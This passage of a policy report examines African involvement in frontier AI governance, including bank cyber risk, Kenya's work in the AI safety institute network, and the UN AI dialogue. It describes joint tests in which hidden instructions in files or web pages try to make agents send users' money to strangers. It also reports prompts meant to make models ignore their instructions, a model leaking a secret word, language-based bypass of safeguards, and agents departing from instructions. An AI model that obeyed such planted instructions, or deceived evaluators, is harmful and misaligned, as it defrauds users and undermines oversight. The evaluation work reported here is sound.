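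### Shared software and correlated failures

In an analysis the IMF published in early May, Tobias Adrian, Tamas Gaidosch and Rangachary Ravikumar argued that advanced models reduce the time and cost of finding and exploiting flaws, which makes attackers more likely to find and target weaknesses in widely used systems at the same time. Cyber risk is therefore increasingly a risk of "correlated failures" among institutions that share software, a risk that had also worried South Africa's Prudential Authority.

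Suppose a country has three large banks, each with a 5 per cent chance of a serious outage in any year. If the banks use separate software and their outages are unrelated, the chance that all three have one in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000, and even then the outages would probably fall on different days. If all the outages come from flaws in one product that the three banks share, the chance is 1 in 20, and the banks would probably go down together. Each bank has the same number of outages over the long run in both cases, but when the banks fail together, customers can't switch to another one while theirs is being repaired.

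The IMF's analysis, which Kutler and Weldon also quote, suggests that extreme losses could trigger funding strains and raise doubts about whether banks are solvent. A bank that cannot process payments may fail to pay what it owes other banks that day. Those banks may not know whether it has a technical fault or has run out of money, and could stop lending to it until they find out. The central bank can lend a single bank cash for a few days, but if most of a country's banks are affected, lending is not enough because customers still have no working way to pay each other.

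The maker of shared software can also protect every customer with a single patch, as happened with wolfSSL. But the FSB has warned about rushed patches, and CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 affected Capitec's customers.

The argument applies to poorer countries as much as to rich ones, and in some of them the effects could be worse. People have fewer alternatives when several systems fail if a few banks and one mobile-money operator handle most payments. An outage would do less immediate harm in places where many people still use cash. A supervisor can find out which of these matters more by asking institutions which suppliers they share, and Nigeria's cybersecurity questionnaire could provide some of the answers. In October the IMF called on policymakers to strengthen their cybersecurity capacity. For a central bank with few technical staff, that may mean training from the IMF or help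 from a neighbour.

### A survey of 130 authorities

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's April study found that few authorities collect data on AI adoption. It also covered 350 financial firms and more than 140 companies that sell AI. The researchers had help from the IMF and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the secretariats of the FSB and the Basel Committee. The survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and had respondents from 151 countries. Only two in ten authorities reported "advanced" adoption of AI, and financial firms were adopting it at more than twice the rate of their supervisors, according to Global News.

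Global News gives no separate results for Africa. The survey had about 620 respondents in 151 countries, an average of roughly four per country, which is too few to be a good guide to any single African country. The South African and Kenyan surveys of their own institutions are much better for that purpose. By conducting them, both countries also joined the minority that collect data on AI adoption, ahead of many wealthier countries.

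The figure on advanced adoption does not measure readiness for Mythos. A supervisor may use AI to sort through banks' reports without knowing anything about exploits, or may be good at checking whether banks install their patches without using AI. Still, the researchers reasonably argued that authorities cannot oversee AI well without hard data about it. The survey closed almost three months before the Mythos announcement, so it cannot show how supervisors responded to the model.

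Its results on suppliers are more relevant to the IMF's argument. Sixty-nine per cent of all respondents relied on OpenAI, just over half used Google's models, and slightly more than a third used Anthropic's. Institutions could evidently use more than one supplier, which reduces the danger if they can switch between them quickly. But all three companies are American, so switching would not remove the danger of another US government order.

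### American and European supervisors in October

By October, supervisors in the United States and Europe were questioning banks in more detail. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed people, says that the Federal Reserve and two other American regulators were asking banks about their use of advanced models, including whether they used Chinese technology, what limits they placed on AI agents, and how they could shut an agent down. Vesti.bg's *Страх от ИИ удар по банките*, a Bulgarian account of the same report, says that the questions went to small and medium-sized banks as well as large ones, and that the regulators were still gathering information rather than imposing requirements.

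European supervisors emphasized recovery. The European Central Bank gave banks until the end of October to submit plans for dealing with AI-enabled cyber threats, including through better backups. It also urged them to map where they and their suppliers used AI, so that they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. British supervisors encouraged the largest banks to look into "bare metal" recovery, which means keeping an entirely separate system ready to take over if an attacker compromises the bank's main technology.

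European banks and regulators had complained about their limited access to Mythos, and they feared that American banks would again be first to test the newest models. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the European Union's financial system, had not waited for access and had already published a report in July, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). African central banks could do similar work through their existing regional bodies, although they have far fewer specialists.

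African supervisors could also copy the European emphasis on recovery, since a supervisor does not need a frontier model to ask a bank to restore its systems from a backup. In April, South Africa's Prudential Authority asked boards to decide who may order recovery, but its communication created no new duties. The European Central Bank, by contrast, asked for plans by a fixed date. A complete standby system is expensive even for a large British bank, so a small lender in Nigeria or Kenya could start with an offline copy of its customers' balances and test at least once a year whether it can reopen using that copy.

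## Safety summits and the network of AI safety institutes: Kenya's place

Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, just as South Africa is the only African member of the Financial Stability Board. The network grew out of a series of summits, so African governments' involvement in it began with what they signed at those summits.

### What the four summits decided

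Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, along with the European Union. The declaration recognised that frontier models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, and singled out cybersecurity as a concern. It was not binding, but the governments at Bletchley also backed a scientific review of the risks, which became the International AI Safety Report. Britain and the United States set up their safety institutes at about the same time.

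The three African countries that signed at Bletchley are also the three with nominees on the panel that advised Bengio and colleagues on the 2026 edition of that report, probably because the review began at Bletchley. Attending in 2023 therefore gave them a small but lasting advisory role. African institutions have also used the finished report. *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026) describes a meeting at Kenya's Daystar University where policymakers and researchers heard its main findings.

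At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. None of the ten countries was African, but ministers from Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed a separate, wider statement on managing AI risks. Sixteen companies also promised to publish how they would handle severe risks from their models.

About 60 countries and organisations signed the Paris statement of February 2025, including Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa and the African Union Commission. Britain and the United States refused. The statement focused more on access, jobs and energy use than on dangerous capabilities. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 ended with a voluntary declaration that stressed sharing AI's benefits and resources more widely. More African governments signed at Paris than at Bletchley, but by then the summits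 had moved away from frontier risk, so counting signatures would exaggerate African influence in that area.

None of these summits took place in Africa. Kenya hosted a large AI meeting in June 2024, but it was a regional forum outside the series. Kenya's delegation to UNESCO reports in *Kenya Hosts The Eastern Africa Sub-Regional Forum for Artificial Intelligence* that 13 ministers and more than 700 participants attended.

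### How the network works

The United States chaired the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had joined the agreement at Seoul but are not separate members. Kenya did not join the agreement at Seoul in May, so it must have joined the network between then and November.

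In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name fits the network's work, which is mostly about how to test models well. Members compare methods, run joint tests and write guidance, but they cannot use the network to require developers to do anything.

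Joining the network does not give a member access to unreleased models either. Institutes get this access mostly through voluntary agreements with individual companies. The American institute, for example, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that let it test major new models before and after release. The company normally still decides whether to release a model, and it can choose which institutes to work with. By spring 2024, many developers had not given any institute their most advanced models before release.

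The European Union is in a stronger position than the other members because its AI Office can demand documents from developers that sell in Europe, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Kenya has no such powers. It has no dedicated AI law and relies on its Data Protection Act of 2019 (International Science Council, 2026). Kenya would therefore need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

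### Who acts for Kenya

Philip Thigo, the Kenyan president's special envoy for technology, represented the country in San Francisco. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reports that he called Kenya a founding member. The Kenya News Agency quotes him as saying that the network aimed to make the benefits of innovation "accessible to all nations".

Reports on the network's joint tests credit a "Kenya AISI", but this seems to be a convenient label, as Segun and colleagues found no dedicated institute in Kenya. They nevertheless count it among only five African states with meaningful activity on AI safety. A country doesn't need an institute to join the network, which also admits government-mandated offices. Kenya appears to have published no budget or staff numbers for its safety work. For comparison, Singapore spends about S$10 million a year on its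 institute, and Japan's has about 23 employees.

Kenya seems to rely partly on people who work elsewhere. Both test reports list Stephanie Kasaon and Michael Michie as contributors. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, by Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), lists co-authors with the same names, presumably the same people, at DAIvolve Technologies, Action Lab and Everse Technology. Using outside researchers is a sensible way to start, but they may be busy when a developer offers a model for a few weeks of testing. An institute needs its own staff to accept such an offer at short notice.

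### Kenya's part in the joint tests

| Exercise | Models tested | Who led it | Kenya's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October to November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | American, British and Singaporean institutes | None reported |
| Multilingual test, finished around February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Singapore, with Japan and Britain | Kiswahili: grading answers and analysing results |
| Test of AI agents, July 2025 | Two unnamed models | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, Britain for cybersecurity | Ten new fraud tasks, and the same work in Kiswahili |

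The three institutes ran the pilot to learn how to test a model together. NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, acknowledges that two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy for current models to reveal much. The institutes had started the pilot before the network first met, so Kenya could hardly have shaped it.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, by Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), describes the broader multilingual test, in which the institutes translated about 700 English prompts into nine other languages, including Kiswahili. Some prompts asked for help with crime or private information, and others tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. A third model graded the answers, and people fluent in each language checked its grades.

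Across all languages, human graders found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Answers in languages other than English were usually slightly worse. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same kind of harm, so a Kenyan company's choice of model could matter a great deal. Kenya's graders found answers that switched between Kiswahili and English, and others that gave part of a dangerous instruction before refusing. One answer contained both a refusal to disclose a secret word and the word itself. The grading model also failed to recognise a plain Kiswahili refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

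Kenya's section of that report mostly lists such examples, whereas Japan and South Korea provided counts and ran further analyses. By the next test, Kenya was writing tasks and publishing full tables of results. Its team had evidently gained skills between the two tests, even without a formal institute.

### What the agents did in Kiswahili

*International Joint Testing Exercise*, by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), describes a test in which the institutes gave two AI agents simulated tools and 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, and the agent passed only if it refused. Others were innocent but involved a file or web page with a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed these if it neither followed the hidden instruction nor refused the task. The remaining tasks were risky or unclear, so a careful agent might have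 to ask the user a question first.

The institutes adapted most of the tasks from existing public tests. Kenya's ten tasks were new and covered fraud, including phishing and impersonation. They made up about 6 per cent of the total, but the institutes translated the set into every language, so testers elsewhere also used Kenya's examples. The subject suited Kenya, whose central bank reports growing losses from mobile-money fraud.

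In Kiswahili, the larger model passed 50.6 per cent of its tasks and the smaller one 19.9 per cent, compared with averages of about 46 and 23 per cent across all languages. The smaller model refused none of the 29 tasks in which a Kiswahili-speaking user openly asked it to leak sensitive information, and only about one in ten such requests in English. A bank that installed it as an assistant without further safeguards would be taking a serious risk in either language.

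One of the Kiswahili results looks wrong. In 13 fraud tasks with a hidden instruction, graders passed the larger model every time in Kiswahili, but only 4 times in English, 3 in Japanese and 1 in Mandarin. The model may have been safer in Kiswahili, but translation errors could also have stopped the hidden instruction from working, or Kenya's graders may have applied the rules differently. Seah and colleagues warn that graders sometimes disagreed about the same behaviour and that translated tools sometimes failed. If the model had passed only 4 of these tasks in Kiswahili, its overall pass rate in that language would have fallen from 50.6 to 44.9 per cent, slightly below the average for all languages.

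This is a reason to be cautious about the whole exercise, which ran each test only once. A second group of Kiswahili speakers could have regraded those 13 tasks in a day or two. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's grades in English. Kenya had no obvious partner in the network to check its grades, because the other countries where Kiswahili is an official language, such as Tanzania and Uganda, are not members.

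The exercise gave good reason to use human graders. The two judge models disagreed with Kenya's graders in about 40 per cent of Kiswahili cases, among the highest rates for any language. Some of the disagreement may be due to grader error, but an institute that relied on an automated judge alone could not have detected it.

Britain led the cybersecurity half of the exercise, which is closer to the danger Mythos posed to banks. Kenya's tasks and its Kiswahili results belong to the half on fraud and data leaks. So Kenya has helped produce evidence about how models behave when a fraudster uses them in East Africa, but a Kenyan bank could not use that evidence to judge whether an agent could break into its servers.

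### Access to unreleased models

There appears to be no public evidence that Kenya has tested a model before its release or signed an agreement with a developer, though such an agreement could be confidential. The joint tests do not suggest one either. Anyone can download the models used in the first two exercises, and in the multilingual and agent exercises Singapore ran the main tests and sent the results to the other members for grading. Some institutes also ran their own tests, including Japan and Australia in the multilingual exercise and France and South Korea in the agent exercise. The reports describe no separate run by Kenya.

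Thigo's remarks also suggest that membership in the network had not brought Kenya early access to models. He spoke at a roundtable on 20 February 2026, in the week of the New Delhi summit and 15 months after Kenya's first meeting with the network. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), he listed access to models for evaluation and safety research among African scientists' needs, and said most African governments lacked the technical talent to carry out AI policies. The roundtable would have been a good occasion to mention early access if Kenya had it.

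Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, argues that countries outside the network miss the chance to shape the safety agenda and test foreign systems. Orembo works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy. The argument is right about joint tests, where Kenya has done work that Nigeria and South Africa have not. It is less convincing about testing unreleased models, because a country could join the network and still have no agreement with Anthropic or OpenAI.

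Developers also have reason to choose their partners carefully because of the risk of leaks. A company will accept that risk more readily if the institute has secure computers and specialists who can find problems the company's staff have missed. Kenya can offer Kiswahili speakers who know how local fraud works, which most developers probably lack. This might be enough for an agreement limited to language and fraud, with the model staying on the company's servers.

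### The Communications Authority's sandbox

Orembo also writes that the Communications Authority of Kenya, which regulates telecommunications and broadcasting, uses a regulatory sandbox to supervise emerging AI applications. A sandbox typically lets a company try a new product on a limited number of customers while the regulator watches.

Suppose a phone company wants an AI agent to answer customers' questions and replace lost SIM cards. In a sandbox, the regulator could see how often the agent gives a new card to the wrong person before millions of people depend on it. This would be useful because much fraud in Kenya begins with a stolen phone number. But the sandbox only covers applications that companies bring to the regulator, and no company would bring in a model to show that criminals could use it to attack M-Pesa.

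The same staff could eventually learn to do both jobs. Orembo calls the sandbox and the network membership encouraging first steps, but argues that Kenya still needs the technical capacity to evaluate and independently test imported frontier systems.

### The absence of finance regulators

No country's finance regulator is a member of the network. Most of the institutes belong to ministries or agencies responsible for technology, industry or standards, such as Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Financial supervisors may have attended meetings or advised their national institute, but the reports on the joint tests credit institutes and government offices, not central banks or financial authorities.

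Central banks in wealthy countries are therefore also outside the network, but the Bank of England can ask the British institute what it found when it tested Mythos. The Central Bank of Kenya could ask Thigo's office, which appears to have no comparable findings to share. South Africa has no member in the network for its Prudential Authority to ask, although the authority did the most among African supervisors to address frontier AI.

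The Central Bank of Kenya, which supervises the country's banks, knows which scams cost customers most and could have helped base the fraud tasks on them. It is unclear whether the institutes consulted it. The Kiswahili findings would be useful to Kenyan banks that plan to give AI agents access to accounts, but the institutes did not name the models they tested, so a bank cannot tell whether it is using one of them.

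### Influence without a testing body

Kenya's membership has changed some of what the network does. The institutes chose languages for which they had fluent speakers, so Kiswahili was probably included because Kenya had joined. Neither test included any other language native to Africa, although Hausa and Amharic, for example, each have tens of millions of speakers. The findings have also reached developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI companies. The Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites the multilingual test and names Kenya among the participants. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

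The Forum is concerned that somebody could use another language to get around safeguards that work in English. If a model refuses to write attack code when asked in English but writes it when asked in Kiswahili, every country is exposed, including those where few people speak Kiswahili. Testing in African languages is therefore relevant to frontier risk everywhere. The evidence is still mixed, because the agent test found no consistent gap between English and other languages. A citation also does not show that any company changed its model as a result.

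Kenya has had less visible influence on the network's methods. Members met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance document. According to the British AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable and get a model to perform at its best. It is meant for independent evaluators and is not binding. Three members also published papers on open questions. Singapore wrote about testing complete AI systems, Canada about what evaluators should disclose, and France about priorities when resources are limited, a subject that would have suited Kenya well.

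Singapore led much of the joint testing even though, like Kenya, it has no companies building frontier models. Its advantage is an institute with a regular budget, software for running the tests and people who could write the instructions for the other participants. Singapore is also far richer than Kenya, where, according to the International Science Council, most money for AI research comes from foreign grants and multinational companies. Still, S$10 million a year is little compared with the cost of developing a frontier model, and several African countries could share the expense.

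Kenya has had more success through diplomacy, which needs fewer engineers. Orwongo (2026), in *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*, credits it with leading governments to adopt a resolution on AI at the UN Environment Assembly in December 2025. A skilled envoy can win a vote there because each government's vote counts equally. Influence in the network of AI safety institutes depends more on writing and running the tests. Kenya has begun to write a few, but it would need permanent staff and its own computing capacity to run them.

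Africa already has some of the necessary expertise, though much of it is outside the Kenyan government. Several of Ireri's co-authors belong to the African Hub on AI Safety at the University of Cape Town. At the February roundtable, the university's Jonathan Shock announced a scheme to share computing power with researchers at other African universities. South Africa is not in the network, so the Cape Town researchers have no national delegation through which to join its tests. Kenya could invite them to work with its team, as it seems to have done with researchers in Kenya.

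## The United Nations dialogue of 2026 and the dispute over what counts as a safety risk

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Unlike the network of AI safety institutes, it is open to every member state of the United Nations. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. African governments could attend without a developer's consent or membership in a small group, but the participants did not agree on which harms the word "safety" covers.

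### The dialogue and the scientific panel

An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General proposed the dialogue in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The body found that cooperation on AI was growing but had left out the Global South, a loose term for poorer countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) explains that the body recommended a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a recurring dialogue in which governments would use that evidence. The General Assembly created both by consensus in August 2025.

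The dialogue cannot bind anybody. Governments, companies and civil society groups make short statements, and two co-chairs summarise where they think the participants agree. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of agreement from 2026: AI's promise for development, the divides in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. None of the four mentions frontier models or cyberattack, although such a short list leaves out much of the discussion. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* notes calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions, so that developing countries can govern AI as well as use it. Poorer countries therefore seem to have had real influence on the agenda, but the dialogue has no power over developers.

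*Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu, 2026) reports that eight of the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are African. That is one in five, close to Africa's share of the world's population. The co-chairs are the journalist Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report. Nominees from Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda could only comment on that report, but the UN panel's African members share responsibility for the panel's findings. The panel assesses evidence but cannot make a developer hand over a model or its test results.

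The panel presented a preliminary report in Geneva after about three months of work. Bilge Demirköz, a panel member, summarised parts of it in the session on safety, which is recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Thematic discussion 3*. She said that developing countries suffer most from fragmented governance, because they rely on models they cannot inspect, audit or adapt, while two countries hold most of the computing power. The panel had documented 40 governance models and ethical guidelines, and found that they are rarely tested, and then only by the companies developing the systems.

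According to Orembo, the panel also found that AI systems are least predictable in places with few resources. It gave the example of machine translations that turned antibiotics into insecticides. The panel treated frontier risk as a concern for poorer countries too. The Universal Postal Union, a UN agency, told the session that the report warns there is no scientific guarantee that autonomous AI agents will follow their instructions, and that evidence of agents departing from them is accumulating.

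Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, cited the preliminary assessment's figure of 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, that are "not meaningfully engaged" in the main international discussions of AI governance. She did not define meaningful engagement, and the number depends heavily on the definition. Kenya, for example, could be counted either way, because it grades Kiswahili answers for the network of safety institutes but there is no public sign that it has tested an unreleased model.

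### What African delegates asked for

The UN produces its transcripts by speech recognition and warns that they are not official records. Two African governments spoke in the safety session, which lasted almost three hours. South Africa's delegate said that the main challenge was "better coordinated, adaptive, and inclusive governance". The delegate named bias, misinformation and cybersecurity threats as risks, and warned that countries pursuing digital sovereignty could end up with incompatible rules. Orembo writes that South Africa also demanded frameworks that reflect developing countries' realities. This demand is not in the transcript, but the transcript appears to skip part of the speech near the end, so the delegate may well have made it.

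Ethiopia asked for shared principles, common terms and compatible standards, which all countries would have a fair chance to shape through the United Nations. Its delegate also spoke about the country's AI institute, a planned AI university, and the African Union's choice of Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed as its champion for AI and digital health.

Neither government asked for access to restricted models or developers' test results, or argued that a wrongly refused loan should count as a safety failure. Pakistan came closest to asking for such access. Its delegate said that "a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess" and asked for shared tools and pooled expertise so that poorer countries could check developers' assurances. Britain's minister, Seema Malhotra, described her country's support for AI tools in more than 40 African languages but did not offer African governments a role in testing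 unreleased models.

The chair also called on Botswana and Togo, but nobody spoke for them. The transcript gives no reason, though the timetable may have contributed. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows the safety session running at the same time as the session on human rights, so a delegation with one AI specialist would have had to choose between them. Travel may have been another obstacle, since one speaker was standing in for an Indian colleague who could not get a visa in time.

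The overlap also separated subjects that Orembo wants to treat together. The human rights session covered transparency, accountability and human oversight, which are the usual remedies for a wrongful automated decision. The safety session was about making national approaches compatible, so participants spent little of it defining safety, as Orembo complains.

Government statements are also an incomplete guide to the harms Africans suffer, because governments cause some of those harms and their delegates are unlikely to raise them in Geneva. For example, Tombe and Kilungu describe how networks of accounts used AI-generated images to promote pro-government hashtags during Kenya's 2024 tax protests.

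### Orembo's argument

Orembo published her essay three weeks after the dialogue. She begins with safety institutes, which test whether a model can help build a weapon, break into a network, deceive its evaluators or act on its own. She considers these capability risks legitimate concerns, but says many of the harms Africans already experience are deployment risks.

Orembo then argues that a company's transparency report protects people only if a journalist or regulator reads it and somebody can act on what it reveals. Many safety proposals, she says, assume that a country has working courts, a data protection authority with real powers, a free press, and jobs that leave written records. Where these are weak, the report may change nothing. The same model can therefore pass every frontier test in London and still do harm in Lagos.

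Finally, she argues that countries that cannot test imported systems depend on results from elsewhere, mostly from places with working courts and regulators. Harms that arise where courts and regulators don't work go unmeasured, and officials can easily assume they are small.

Most of Orembo's argument is hard to dispute. A test of whether a model can write attack code is not designed to show whether a lender treats customers fairly. The UN panel also supports part of the argument, since Demirköz said that evaluators should look beyond the model to its tools, users and surroundings. The argument is weaker on scale, because Orembo names credit scoring, digital identity and automated welfare as sources of harm but gives no figures for how many people they affect.

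### A credit score with nobody to question it

Credit scoring shows why such harm is real but hard to count. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications, half from salaried employees and half from market traders and other informal workers. In each group, 450 of the 500 applicants would repay. The scoring system was trained on payslips and bank statements, which the traders do not have.

| | Salaried employees | Informal workers |
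|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Would repay if they got a loan | 450 | 450 |
| Get a loan | 450 | 100 |
| Repay it | 430 | 95 |
| Would have repaid but are refused | 20 | 355 |

The lender made 550 loans, and borrowers repaid 525 of them, or about 95 per cent. But the system also refused 355 informal workers who would have repaid. The lender's data do not show this mistake, because they record repayment only for loans it made. To find it, an auditor would have to lend to some of the refused applicants as an experiment, or trace those who borrowed elsewhere.

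A refused trader could also expose the mistake by demanding reasons, correcting her record or going to court. If the law gives her no right to reasons, or the court takes years, she has no practical way to do so. A frontier test would not help her either, because the scoring system might be a simple statistical formula that cannot write attack code.

Assessing credit risk is the most common use of AI among Kenyan financial institutions, but this does not show how many people lenders wrongly refuse. A fair assessment also has to compare the system with earlier lending practice. If loan officers used to turn away every trader without a payslip, the 100 loans in the example are an improvement, even though the system is still unfair to the other 355.

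At least one formal investigation has taken place in a related field. The African Observatory on Responsible AI, a project of the research organisation Global Center on AI Governance, cites an inquiry in South Africa into alleged racial discrimination by medical schemes (a form of health insurance) that use digital and AI systems. Such an inquiry needs institutions that can demand documents from companies, and Orembo says many countries lack such institutions.

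Finance is probably one of the easier places to deal with deployment risk. An adviser from the United Arab Emirates told the safety session that a country may strictly regulate AI in banking, because it already regulates banks, but have nobody in charge of AI in other fields. A central bank needs no international agreement to order a lender to explain loan refusals or to test its system on informal workers.

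### The case for capability risk

Researchers who worry mainly about frontier models can accept all of this and still disagree with Orembo about priorities. They reply that a government can regulate its own lenders but can't control somebody else's model. If Zambia banned its banks from using a dangerous model, a criminal abroad could still use it against them. Because international meetings are short and specialists are few, these researchers think both should focus on dangers that no country can deal with alone.

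Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) make the fullest version of this case from an African perspective in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. Several of them belong to the ILINA Program, whose researchers include students at Strathmore University in Kenya. They define highly capable AI as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and they expect the leading models to reach this level in five to ten years. They describe six dangers: a harsher economy, deadlier armed conflict, more durable authoritarian rule, manipulation, the loss of local cultures, and AI that nobody can control.

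Their discussion of conflict is the part most relevant to banks. They write that AI could make cyberattacks faster and more successful by finding software flaws automatically and running many attacks at once. Attacks would also be harder to trace and could hit countries outside the conflict. They published this 16 months before Anthropic announced Mythos, and their prediction about finding flaws has held up well.

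They also answer the objection that armed groups in poor countries lack the skills and computers to use such systems. Foreign governments could supply the systems, as some already supply drones. Smugglers could bring them in, people could adapt commercial products, and prices would fall. The answer applies even more strongly to bank robbery, since a criminal can attack a Ghanaian bank from another country.

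Loss of control is the hardest danger to assess because nobody knows how likely it is. Abungu and colleagues argue that developers still have no reliable way to make the most advanced models act in line with human values, and that failing to do so could cause enormous loss of life, possibly human extinction. If they are right, staying out of AI would not protect a country. The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report told the Geneva session that frontier risks "cannot be dismissed as speculative", citing laboratory studies and real incidents. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, said that a malfunction in one country could disrupt shared infrastructure in another, and listed financial services among the industries that most urgently need standards for AI agents.

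Abungu's group and Orembo both start from the fact that courts, regulators and civil society are weak in many poorer countries. Orembo concludes that testers should study how ordinary systems behave there. Abungu's group concludes that a more powerful system will do more damage there, so being concerned about AI "in a general way will not suffice". The two conclusions are compatible.

Several of the paper's six dangers are deployment risks in Orembo's sense. A government has to install a surveillance system before using it for repression, and a good privacy law or an honest court could stop that, however capable the model. The same is true of an employer who replaces workers. Only cyberattack, loss of control and weapons in foreign hands can harm a country that has kept the technology out. The case for treating capability risk separately depends on these three, so it is narrower than the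 paper suggests but no less serious.

A further difficulty is that a government with no AI developers in its country has little influence over how these systems are developed. Abungu's group want everybody who cares about people in the Global South to use whatever influence they have. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023), Abungu, Malonza and Adan had already considered what such countries can do about catastrophic AI risk. An official in Lusaka might reasonably decide that capability risk is the larger danger and still spend most of the week on lenders, because that work is more likely to succeed.

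Domestic rules also offer some protection against cyberattacks. They cannot stop somebody abroad from trying, but a regulator that makes banks patch quickly and keep offline backups reduces the damage. Such rules would achieve much less against loss of control.

### Whether the two agendas can share staff and money

The African Observatory on Responsible AI sent the UN a written submission after consulting researchers and officials across the continent. It was one of about 1,600 contributions, if the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* is accurate. The submission follows the African Union's AI strategy in putting cyber threats in the same category as bias, privacy breaches and job losses. The people consulted evidently did not divide these risks into two rival agendas.

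Some African researchers already work on both. Research ICT Africa describes a September 2025 webinar at which Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI, a health technology company, explained how he had prompted an AI system called Moremi Bio to design toxic substances, without safeguards to stop it. A design is far from a weapon, but Akogo, who builds medical AI, had produced evidence about a frontier risk without needing a restricted model.

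A common list of risks does not pay anybody's salary, however, and the two kinds of work need different things:

| | Checking a credit-scoring system | Testing whether a model can break into a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Main specialists | Statisticians, lawyers, people who know the borrowers | Security engineers |
| Material | The lender's records, including refusals | The model, and a copy of the bank's systems |
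| Whose cooperation it needs | The lender's, which a regulator can compel | The developer's, if the model is restricted |
| What both can use | Secure computers, test designers, speakers of local languages, incident reports | The same |

Most of the specialists cannot do each other's work. A security engineer who can attack a payment server may not know how to tell whether a lender is refusing good customers. At a central bank with two people who understand AI, the two kinds of work therefore compete for their time. A larger institution, such as a university centre or a body that several governments fund, could employ both kinds of specialist and have them share the same computers.

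The Observatory's complaint about funding supports sharing a single testing programme. It says that African AI initiatives tend to start from nothing, run out of money and collapse, and that the next one then repeats the cycle. Two separate testing programmes would probably both collapse for the same reason. The Observatory prefers to strengthen existing organisations, such as Smart Africa and AUDA-NEPAD, the African Union's development agency, and to pool their funding. Orembo also favours pooling, through a regional safety institute.

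But the submission does not rank its requests or give their costs. It asks for a global fund for computing power, public education about AI, a convention on AI and human rights, a system of redress for people whom AI harms, and travel money for African participants. Computers for training models in African languages could be very useful, but they would not help a microfinance bank install software patches. Ranking the requests would be hard because, if donors paid for only one, supporters of the others would lose out.

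Some of the Observatory's proposals would serve both sides with little extra work. It wants checks on AI systems after they are installed, and procedures for withdrawing those that fail. A supervisor examining a bank's scoring system could also ask what the bank's AI agents are allowed to do, and whether any of them could move money without approval. The Observatory also wants the UN panel to collect evidence region by region, including on safety testing. The panel's eight African members could press for that.

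Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* describes a network of institutions in Africa, Asia and Latin America that will evaluate how AI affects people in local conditions. Several organisations promised to contribute multilingual tests and incident-reporting tools. The network's stated purpose is closer to Orembo's concerns, but incident reports are equally useful against cyberattacks. The adviser from the United Arab Emirates pointed out in Geneva that when an AI system fails in one country, regulators elsewhere have no guaranteed way of hearing about it before the same thing happens to them.

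Costa Rica proposed that countries agree on comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the next dialogue, which will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. African regulators could propose that lenders use these reports to record wrongful loan refusals as well as intrusions. Otherwise the new system might count only the incidents that safety institutes already study.

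## Why wealthy countries dominate: the causes tested against the cases

The scores in the table are judgments of how far African institutions took part in each of the six cases. They cover only frontier risk, so rules on credit scoring do not count, and they reflect what was public by December 2026.

| Case | Setting the agenda | Access to models | Producing evidence | Making the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
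| Restricted release of Mythos | None | None known, though anyone may apply since October | None | None |
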